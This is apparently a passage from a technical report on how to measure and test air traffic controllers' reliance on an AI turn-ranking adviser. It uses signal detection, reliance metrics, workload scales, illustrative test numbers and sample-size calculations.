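The agreement rate is the share of all decisions that match the advice. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which operators change their answer to match the advice. Neither rate distinguishes correct from incorrect advice. The agreement rate also counts cases in which operators would have made the same choice without the advice.

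Response time is just as ambiguous. A controller who accepts a turn in 3 seconds may have found the display clear or may not have read it. Comparing times for safe and unsafe turns helps. Controllers who take 6 seconds over both probably aren't noticing the errors. If they take 6 seconds over safe turns and 14 over unsafe ones, something has made them hesitate, even if they then accept the turn.

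### Two displays compared

In an illustrative test, the adviser's first-ranked turn is safe in 160 of 200 conflicts. Controllers use display A in one run and display B in another.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe turns accepted, of 160 | 150 (94%) | 144 (90%) |
| Unsafe turns accepted, of 40 | 30 (75%) | 12 (30%) |
| All turns accepted | 90% | 78% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 87.4% |

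A decision is correct if the controller's final turn is safe. The last row assumes that controllers find a safe turn in 70 per cent of the conflicts where they reject the advice. With A they reject 20 turns and replace 14 of them safely, so 164 decisions are correct. With B they reject 44 and replace an average of 30.8 safely, so an average of 174.8 decisions are correct. Controllers therefore make more correct decisions with B, even though A has the higher acceptance rate.

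This result depends on how well controllers do alone. If they found a safe turn in fewer than 25 per cent of the conflicts where they rejected the advice, A would lead to more correct decisions.

Whether B leads to fewer unsafe turns than A also depends on the error rate. At work, where one suggested turn in 500 is unsafe, nearly all of the extra turns that controllers reject with B would be safe. B would lead to fewer unsafe turns only if less than about 2.3 per cent of the controllers' replacements were unsafe. The team therefore has to measure how often those replacements are unsafe in ordinary traffic as well as in the difficult test traffic.

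### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to advice by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. With H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate, the two measures are:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

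The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A sensitivity of zero means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. A negative bias means they lean towards accepting.

| | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 1.534 | 0.674 | 0.86 | −1.10 |
| Display B | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

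Controllers distinguish safe turns from unsafe ones much better with B, and are less biased towards accepting them. But B still fails P1, because controllers reject only 70 per cent of unsafe turns and also reject 10 per cent of safe ones. Rejecting 80 per cent of unsafe turns and 5 per cent of safe ones requires a sensitivity of about 2.49.

The team can use this calculation to avoid trying the wrong remedy. Suppose the team responds to B's failure with a general warning that makes controllers more cautious but no better at spotting errors. If they become cautious enough to reject 80 per cent of unsafe turns, they will also reject about 17 per cent of safe ones. To meet both limits, controllers need better information or more skill at using it.

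Sensitivity is hard to measure for one person. A controller who sees five unsafe turns may reject them all, which makes the acceptance rate zero, and z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials, which turns 0 out of 5 into 0.083. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of trials, or 0.1 here. The choice of correction changes the controller's estimated sensitivity by about 0.1, while accepting one unsafe turn instead of none changes it by about 0.5. The team should choose the correction in advance and avoid ranking individual controllers on so few trials.

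The formulas also assume that the evidence for safe and for unsafe turns follows two bell curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) instead uses A′ and B″, which don't rely on bell curves. The team should also report the two acceptance rates whichever version it uses, because P1 sets limits on rates, not on sensitivity.

### Whether the advice changed the decision

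An acceptance rate doesn't show what people would have done without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They then calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which people moved to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which people kept the right answer.

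These correspond to H and 1 − F in the formula for P1's provisional threshold, where H and F stand for different rates than they do in signal detection. The table gives a set of first choices that fits the two displays, apart from rounding.

| First choice and adviser's turn | Conflicts | Safe final turns with A | Safe final turns with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| First choice unsafe, adviser's turn safe | 40 | 36 (RAIR 90%) | 33 (RAIR 82.5%) |
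| First choice safe, adviser's turn unsafe | 28 | 8 (RSR 29%) | 22 (RSR 79%) |
| Both unsafe | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 164 | 175 |

B's advantage comes entirely from controllers keeping their own safe turns. Controllers using B safely resolve 22 conflicts that following the adviser would not have resolved, but fail to resolve 7 that following it would have.

Neither rate includes the 12 conflicts in which both turns were unsafe. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring the influence of the advice, since the controllers had already made their own mistake. But the team is worried about cases where both the controller and the adviser miss a third aircraft, so P1 should continue to count every unsafe turn.

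In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 online participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong. Highlighting the words behind the advice raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which could be chance. Average trust was 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

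Participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both correct and incorrect, as shown by a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlights did more than increase agreement, because otherwise RSR would have fallen significantly. This is too strong, since RSR may have fallen by too little to detect. Participants were also right only about 55 per cent of the time before they saw the advice, so they had little knowledge with which to judge it.

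*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) should be reported separately. Explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A single switching rate would have combined switches to correct advice with switches to incorrect advice.

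A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead in a similar way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 37.7 per cent of wrong advice when they saw explanations and 40.0 per cent when they didn't, and the study found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

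Asking people for a first answer can change how much they rely on the advice. *Beyond AI advice* avoids this, where necessary, by using a comparison group without the AI. Suppose controllers without the adviser choose a safe turn in 75 per cent of the conflicts where its advice would have been right, and those with the adviser do so in 93 per cent. The advice has produced 18 of a possible 25 percentage points of improvement, or 72 per cent. Nobody has to answer twice, but the result describes the group rather than any one controller.

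### Following too much advice, or the wrong advice

If controllers accept too many of an aid's unsafe turns, they may be following its advice too often, or about as often as they should but in the wrong conflicts. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely each option is to be right.

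Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. Here is an illustrative set of 100 conflicts in which the controller's first turn differs from the adviser's:

| Conflicts | Adviser's turn safe | Controller's first turn safe | Times controllers followed the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in clear weather | 90% | 70% | 50 |
| 40 near storms | 60% | 80% | 20 |

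With one point for each safe turn, the calculation needs four scores:

1. **Baseline: 78.** This is the better of two fixed policies. Always following the adviser gives 54 + 24 = 78 safe turns, and never following it gives 42 + 32 = 74.
2. **Benchmark: 86.** The ideal decision-maker follows the adviser in clear weather (54) and the controller near storms (32).
3. **Best score at the controllers' reliance level: 84.** The controllers followed 70 turns, not the ideal 60. The best way to follow 70 is to choose all 60 in clear weather and only 10 near storms, which gives 54 + 6 + 24.
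4. **Actual score: 80.** The controllers got 45 + 7 safe turns in clear weather and 12 + 16 near storms.

The benchmark is 8 points above the baseline, and Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of that gap:

Reliance loss = (86 − 84) ÷ 8 = 25%

Discrimination loss = (84 − 80) ÷ 8 = 50%

Getting controllers to follow the adviser less often could recover at most two safe turns in 100, whereas helping them tell which turns to follow could recover four. A storm label is therefore more promising than a general warning.

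Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school logic questions, in which people appeared to over-rely on explained advice. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely.

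This approach bases the judgement of reliance on what the person could have known. A controller who follows a recommended turn with a 90 per cent chance of being safe hasn't over-relied in Guo and colleagues' sense, even if the turn turns out to be unsafe. Under P1, that case is a failure, which is right for a safety requirement but unfair as a judgement of the controller. If even the ideal decision-maker couldn't meet P1 with the information on the display, more training won't help and the team has to change the display.

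The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because researchers can't observe how often the advice is right in identical cases. The main reanalyses assume the ideal decision-maker could have predicted each known outcome, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases. Their method also assumes a choice between two answers, whereas a controller can edit the turn that the adviser suggests.

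### Situation awareness and workload

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) uses the same kind of frozen simulation as the test in the SAFE-AI framework. The experimenter blanks the displays and compares the operator's answers with what the simulator has recorded. For the adviser, the questions could cover all three levels:

- **Perceive:** which aircraft has the adviser not checked?
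- **Understand:** which two aircraft are in conflict?
- **Project:** will the proposed turn bring any aircraft within five miles of another?

Scores can overstate what controllers know because some correct answers are guesses. If 70 per cent of controllers answer a yes-or-no question correctly, perhaps only 40 per cent know the answer and half of the rest guess right. SAGAT is also partly a test of memory because the displays are blank during questioning, so a controller who knows where to look for a distance may still score badly. Repeated questions about unchecked aircraft can teach controllers to look for them. To limit this, the team can mix in questions on other subjects and measure P1 in runs without freezes.

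The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a common measure of workload. After a run, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number always means a greater load. The simple version averages the six ratings. In the full version, operators also choose which scale matters more in each of the 15 possible pairs, and each rating is weighted by how often they chose its scale.

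| | Mental | Physical | Time | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (illustrative) | 80 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Weight | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The simple average is 50, but the weighted average is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65, so the team must use the same averaging method for every display. A low score can also mean that controllers have stopped checking. A single rating for a whole run can fail to reflect a dangerous minute in the middle.

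### How studies mix trust with reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined 22 experiments and counted their measures:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switching rate | 8 |
| People's confidence in their own decisions | 8 |
| Standard scale of trust in automation | 5 |
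| Other trust ratings | 4 |

The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider research on AI advice probably measures appropriate reliance less well than the studies in this table do.

Studies also use the same word for different measures. Some researchers call it "appropriate trust" when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, although that is behaviour, not an attitude. Guo and colleagues note that a 2019 study of hotel reviews measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations. By that measure, controllers trust display A more than B, even if a questionnaire would show the opposite. The rate of "overreliance" with display B is 30 per cent if the word means accepting unsafe turns, but 21 per cent if it means giving up a safe first choice for an unsafe turn.

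*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* also criticizes studies for often treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing. A report on the adviser should therefore give each measure's formula and the number of conflicts it covers.

### Which measure fits which requirement

In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) classify trust, situation awareness and workload as measures of how people and machines interact, and reliance as a measure of performance. They argue that testers need both kinds of measure because a mission's outcome doesn't reveal every weakness in the team. In tests of the adviser, controllers' behaviour should decide whether they pass, and the other measures can help explain a failure.

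| Requirement or decision | Measure that decides it | Measure that helps explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P4: reject unsafe turns, accept safe ones | The two rejection rates, reported separately | Sensitivity, bias and SAGAT |
| P2: replace an unsafe turn in time | Share of conflicts with a safe instruction in time | Time taken for each step |
| P3: keep the skill to work unaided | Share of safe turns without the adviser | SAGAT without the adviser |
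| F2: highlight unchecked aircraft | Replay of recorded traffic | SAGAT question about unchecked aircraft |
| F7: label turns near storms | Replay for the label; rejection rates with and without it for its effect | Number of turns controllers expect to be safe |
| Choice between displays that meet P1 | NASA-TLX | Ratings on the separate scales |

The team doesn't use agreement rates, switching rates or a general trust score to judge whether any of these requirements is met. If controllers fail P1 and can't name the unchecked aircraft when the simulation freezes, the team should redesign the highlight. If they can name it but still accept the turn, they may not understand what the highlight means or may have no time to find another turn. The team should then look at training and the time budget, because a more visible highlight wouldn't help much.

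## Testing whether the requirements improve decisions

If controllers reject 82 per cent of unsafe turns and 4 per cent of safe ones in test T1, they meet P1. But they might have done just as well without the highlight on unchecked aircraft (F2), or without the adviser. The team can find out only by comparing controllers' performance with and without each on equally difficult traffic.

### Four conditions to compare

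| Condition | Safe final turns (illustrative) | What the team can't know without it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers alone | 85% | Whether the adviser helps at all |
| Adviser alone | 90% | Whether controllers improve on its advice |
| Both, without F2 | 88% | Whether F2 caused any improvement |
| Both, with F2 | 93% | Whether the finished product works |

With these results, F2 adds five percentage points. Without F2, controllers did better with the adviser than alone, but worse than if they had accepted every first-ranked turn, so their overrides did more harm than good. A team that tested only controllers alone and the finished product would see a gain of eight points but could not tell whether F2 contributed.

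The two versions of the display must differ only in F2, and controllers need equal training on both. The "adviser alone" condition needs no controllers, because engineers can replay the conflicts and count how often the first-ranked turn is safe. This condition provides a comparison and doesn't commit anyone to removing the controller.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number favours the combination.

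| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
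| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The AI therefore helped people on average, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent, still below the AI's own 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

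The adviser belongs to the less promising group because it is right more often than controllers alone and offers a choice between fixed options. The team therefore can't assume that a controller's approval makes the result safer. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, which may not show up in an average accuracy score.

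Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference to the results. The comparison was between experiments that also differed in many other ways, and most of the variation remained unexplained. The finding is a good reason not to expect explanations to help in general, but it can't show whether a particular highlight helps controllers notice a missing aircraft.

Another possibility is that participants had too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two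 alone (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the pair tended to do better (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48).

No study had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for this pattern. Only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback. For the adviser, the finding supports giving feedback in training, as F25 does. The final test should leave feedback out, because controllers rarely get any at work.

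### Why predictions and preferences mislead

Asking controllers to predict which turn the adviser will rank first, or to say which display they like, would be easier than testing their decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both methods with online participants. In a proxy task, which stands in for the real one, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge a plate of food to be above a certain fat content. In the actual task, 102 people judged the plates themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

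| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Actual task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The accuracy scores in the proxy task did not show that one explanation would help people catch more errors. In the actual task, most people preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore it. Thinking aloud may also force people to study it. When 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. The team should therefore not ask participants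 to think aloud in test T1.

The actual task also shows why a test needs the "aid alone" condition. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its advice and 74 per cent with advice and explanations. But if the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, as it was in the proxy task, people could have done as well by accepting all its advice.

### Five stages of testing

A full simulation with controllers is expensive, so cheaper stages should remove weak designs first. Some problems appear only later, in live traffic.

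| Stage | What it can reject | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review against a checklist | A display that lacks necessary information | Whether controllers use the information |
| Part-task trial | A highlight that controllers can't find even when they look for it | Whether they notice it while busy |
| Full simulation | A design that fails P1 or P2 | How controllers respond when errors are very rare |
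| Shadow use | An adviser that makes too many errors in live traffic | Whether controllers on duty would follow those errors |
| Monitoring in service | An adviser, or a habit of using it, that gets worse | Whether another display would do better |

**Expert review.** The MITRE guide includes a checklist, based on its ten themes, for reviewing an existing system. McDermott and colleagues tried it on a prototype for commanding uncrewed vehicles. They first used a questionnaire, but the answers became shorter and less useful as it went on, so they recommend interviews. Reviewers praised a progress bar that described what the software was working on, but found that some automatically started plans appeared without explanation, so operators had to investigate why. An expert could find a similar gap in the adviser in an afternoon, before anyone builds a simulator test.

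A part-task trial isolates one piece of the job. For example, controllers could look at a still picture of 20 aircraft for five seconds and point to the one highlighted because the adviser hasn't checked it. If most of them can't, the highlight won't work in a busy simulation either. But this is a proxy task, so the team shouldn't use it to choose between two highlights if controllers can find both. The food experiment suggests that such a trial could miss the difference that matters.

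The NRC's review model for nuclear plants gives useful rules for the full-simulation stage of testing. Participants should be people who do the job, trained until their performance is stable. They should not be members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews picked for their skill. A pilot study with different participants should come first.

The simulated traffic needs its own check, because if simulated aircraft turn faster than real ones, a late instruction that works in the simulator may fail with real aircraft. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) replicated 31 exercises from a controllers' assessment course and compared the errors with thresholds based on instructors' advice.

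The next stage is shadow use, in which the adviser runs on live traffic but the controllers on duty don't see the turns it proposes. Engineers record each turn and simulate where it would have led. If the adviser proposes no unsafe turns in 1,500 conflicts, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it would propose them in fewer than one in 500. A second controller could also watch the advice and say what they would do, but they would seldom see an unsafe turn.

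**Monitoring in service.** The NRC's review model has a separate element for monitoring human performance, according to EverySpec (2004), a library of technical standards. In air traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes controllers treating false alerts, implausible predictions and unsuitable solutions as signs of growing risk. Their responses include switching off specific functions in some situations and calling technical support. Air traffic systems already log controllers' actions and voice communications, which provides much of the data needed for monitoring. The team should decide in advance what will trigger a response. For example, it could switch off rankings near storms if replays show more than one unsafe turn in 100 there.

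### How many unsafe turns a test needs

Suppose controllers see 14 unsafe turns and reject all of them. If their true rejection rate were only 80 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 per cent. With 13 turns, the chance would be 5.5 per cent. Fourteen is therefore the smallest number that gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 80 per cent. Since one turn in ten is unsafe in T1, the test needs about 140 conflicts. Every unsafe turn that controllers accept makes the necessary test longer:

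| Unsafe turns accepted | Unsafe turns needed | Conflicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 140 |
| 1 | 22 | 220 |
| 2 | 30 | 300 |

The team has to choose a row before the test, because if it kept adding conflicts until the results looked good, it would pass too many weak designs.

A good design is also likely to fail a short test. If controllers' true rate of rejecting unsafe turns is 86 per cent, they will reject all 14 unsafe turns in only 12 per cent of tests. The team needs about 250 unsafe turns to give this design an 80 per cent chance of passing, or about 83 if the true rate is 90 per cent. The team also needs to test P1's limit on rejecting safe turns. A test with 140 conflicts has 126 safe turns, and controllers can reject at most two of them if the team wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent.

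All these numbers assume independent trials. Five responses from one controller provide less information than one response from each of five controllers, because a person who misses one unchecked aircraft will probably miss others. A standard correction multiplies the number of trials by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of unsafe turns each controller sees, and ρ measures how alike one controller's responses are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With five unsafe turns each and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. The 83 unsafe turns become about 150, which requires 30 controllers handling 50 conflicts each, and the 250 become 450, which requires 90 controllers. Longer sessions can't remove the need for many controllers, because even with unlimited conflicts per controller, the team would need at least 250 × 0.2 = 50 of them for the larger sample.

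Few teams can recruit 90 air traffic controllers. It may be easier to improve a display until controllers reject 90 per cent of unsafe turns than to prove that a display passes when their true rejection rate is 86 per cent. If a team can run only the 14-turn test, it is best to have 14 controllers each see one unsafe turn among ten conflicts. The unsafe turns should also come from different conflicts, or the result may apply only to one traffic pattern.

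### Margins for workload and decision time

Controllers could meet P1 by checking everything slowly and exhausting themselves, so the team also needs to show that F2 doesn't increase workload or decision time unacceptably. The usual method is a non-inferiority test. The team decides in advance the largest increase it would accept, called the margin, and F2 passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change is below that margin.

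Suppose 30 controllers use the display with and without F2:

| Measure | Average change with F2 (illustrative) | 95% confidence interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | +1.5 | −1.9 to 4.9 | 5 | Pass |
| Decision time, in seconds | +0.3 | −0.6 to 1.2 | 1 | Not shown |

Neither change is statistically significant, but the time could have increased by as much as 1.2 seconds, more than the team was willing to accept. The team needs more data or a faster display.

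The time margin can be based on the 60-second conflict in which controllers took 50 seconds on average to replace an unsafe turn. If the times for each step vary independently, one extra second raises the share of late overrides from about 16 to 19 per cent, and three extra seconds raise it to 24 per cent. Workload has no similar calculation, so experienced controllers and the people responsible for safety have to set that margin by judgement.

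### What changes with repeated use

A one-day test measures how controllers use an unfamiliar aid. After three months they may trust it too much, ignore it or have learned its weaknesses. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects. Here they are for week 12, with illustrative shares of safe turns:

| Effect | Comparison in week 12 | Result |
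|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the adviser (93%) against never using it (85%) | +8 points |
| Habituation | Use since week 1 (89%) against first use (93%) | −4 points |
| Global | Use since week 1 (89%) against never using it (85%) | +4 points |
| Skilling | Adviser just removed after regular use (82%) against never using it (85%) | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a one-day test would show twice the benefit that remains after 12 weeks and would not detect the loss of skill.

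To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people always have the aid, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. They warn against the common alternative of switching the aid on and off at random for each decision, because people then carry habits from one decision to the next and the comparison no longer measures the effect of constant use.

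The recommended trial needs many people. In one simulation of growing overreliance, it needed at least 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than the on-and-off design when earlier use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest considering a simpler trial when participants are scarce, with one group that always has the aid and one that never does. This simpler trial suits air traffic control. At the end of the trial, the team could remove the adviser from the group that had it for one simulator session to measure the skilling effect. This would strengthen P3, which compares controllers with their own earlier scores and can't separate the adviser's effect from other changes over six months.

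The pattern of effects also suggests what to change. If the adviser does harm at first but helps later, controllers need realistic practice before live use, or an interface that is easier to learn. If the benefit fades, the researchers suggest refresher training or showing advice only where it is most likely to help. Interviews can then show whether controllers have begun to accept all the aid's advice or ignore it.

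### Field trials

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, using an AI tool and one human reviewer. Only 68 trials took place in real working settings, and only 51 of the 274 examined how repeated use changed the effect. The review included only trials that compared decisions with and without the aid. Such a comparison can show that an aid helps but not which part of the display is responsible.

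A field trial of F2 would have to give every controller the adviser and vary only the highlight. Controllers in one room talk to each other, so the team should randomise whole centres, perhaps by introducing F2 at each centre on a randomly chosen date. Wang and Baiocchi cite a 2026 trial of a decision aid for stroke care, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, which also randomised clusters instead of individuals.

The main obstacle to a field trial is that errors are rare. Even if F2 raised the rejection of unsafe turns from 45 to 75 per cent, a very large effect, the trial would need about 40 unsafe turns in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. At one unsafe turn in 500, that means 20,000 conflicts per group, or 1,000 shifts, before any correction for similarities within a centre. Smaller effects would take far longer to detect. The decision on whether F2 is safe to introduce therefore has to be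 based on simulator results. A field trial is better suited to measuring frequent outcomes, such as decision time and the rejection of safe turns.

### When a feature passes but decisions don't improve

Suppose F2 works in every replay, but controllers reject 50 per cent of unsafe turns with it and 45 per cent without it. The team should first check whether the test could have detected a useful gain. With 20 unsafe turns per version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −26 to 36 points, so F2 might still be enough to reach 80 per cent. With 150 per version, it runs from about −6 to 16 points. (Both intervals treat the trials as independent.) The larger test shows that F2 can't meet P1 in its present form, and the other measurements may suggest why:

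| Result with F2 | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers reject more unsafe turns, but their final turns are no safer | They replace one unsafe turn with another | Better checks on the controller's own turn (F21) |
| They catch more missing aircraft but fewer storms | They take the absence of a highlight as a sign of safety | Redesign the highlight and storm display together |
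| They improve in the first hour only | The highlight has become familiar and they ignore it | Fewer false highlights, or refresher training |
| Nothing changes | The presumed cause was wrong | The other explanation on record |

If the design misses the 80 per cent threshold, the team must not lower the threshold to let it pass. The NRC's model requires the developer to resolve failures on pass-or-fail measures before the design is accepted, and the same rule would suit the adviser. Each new attempt needs controllers who haven't seen the earlier tests, and it gives the design another chance to pass by luck. A design that just misses the standard and has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time would have a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so the team should report every attempt.

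If a revised F2 still makes no difference, the team should remove it. If no version of the display meets P1, the adviser could stop ranking turns and show only the predicted gaps. If controllers choose a safe turn in 85 per cent of conflicts without the adviser and 84 per cent with its best version, the air traffic service has no safety reason to introduce it.
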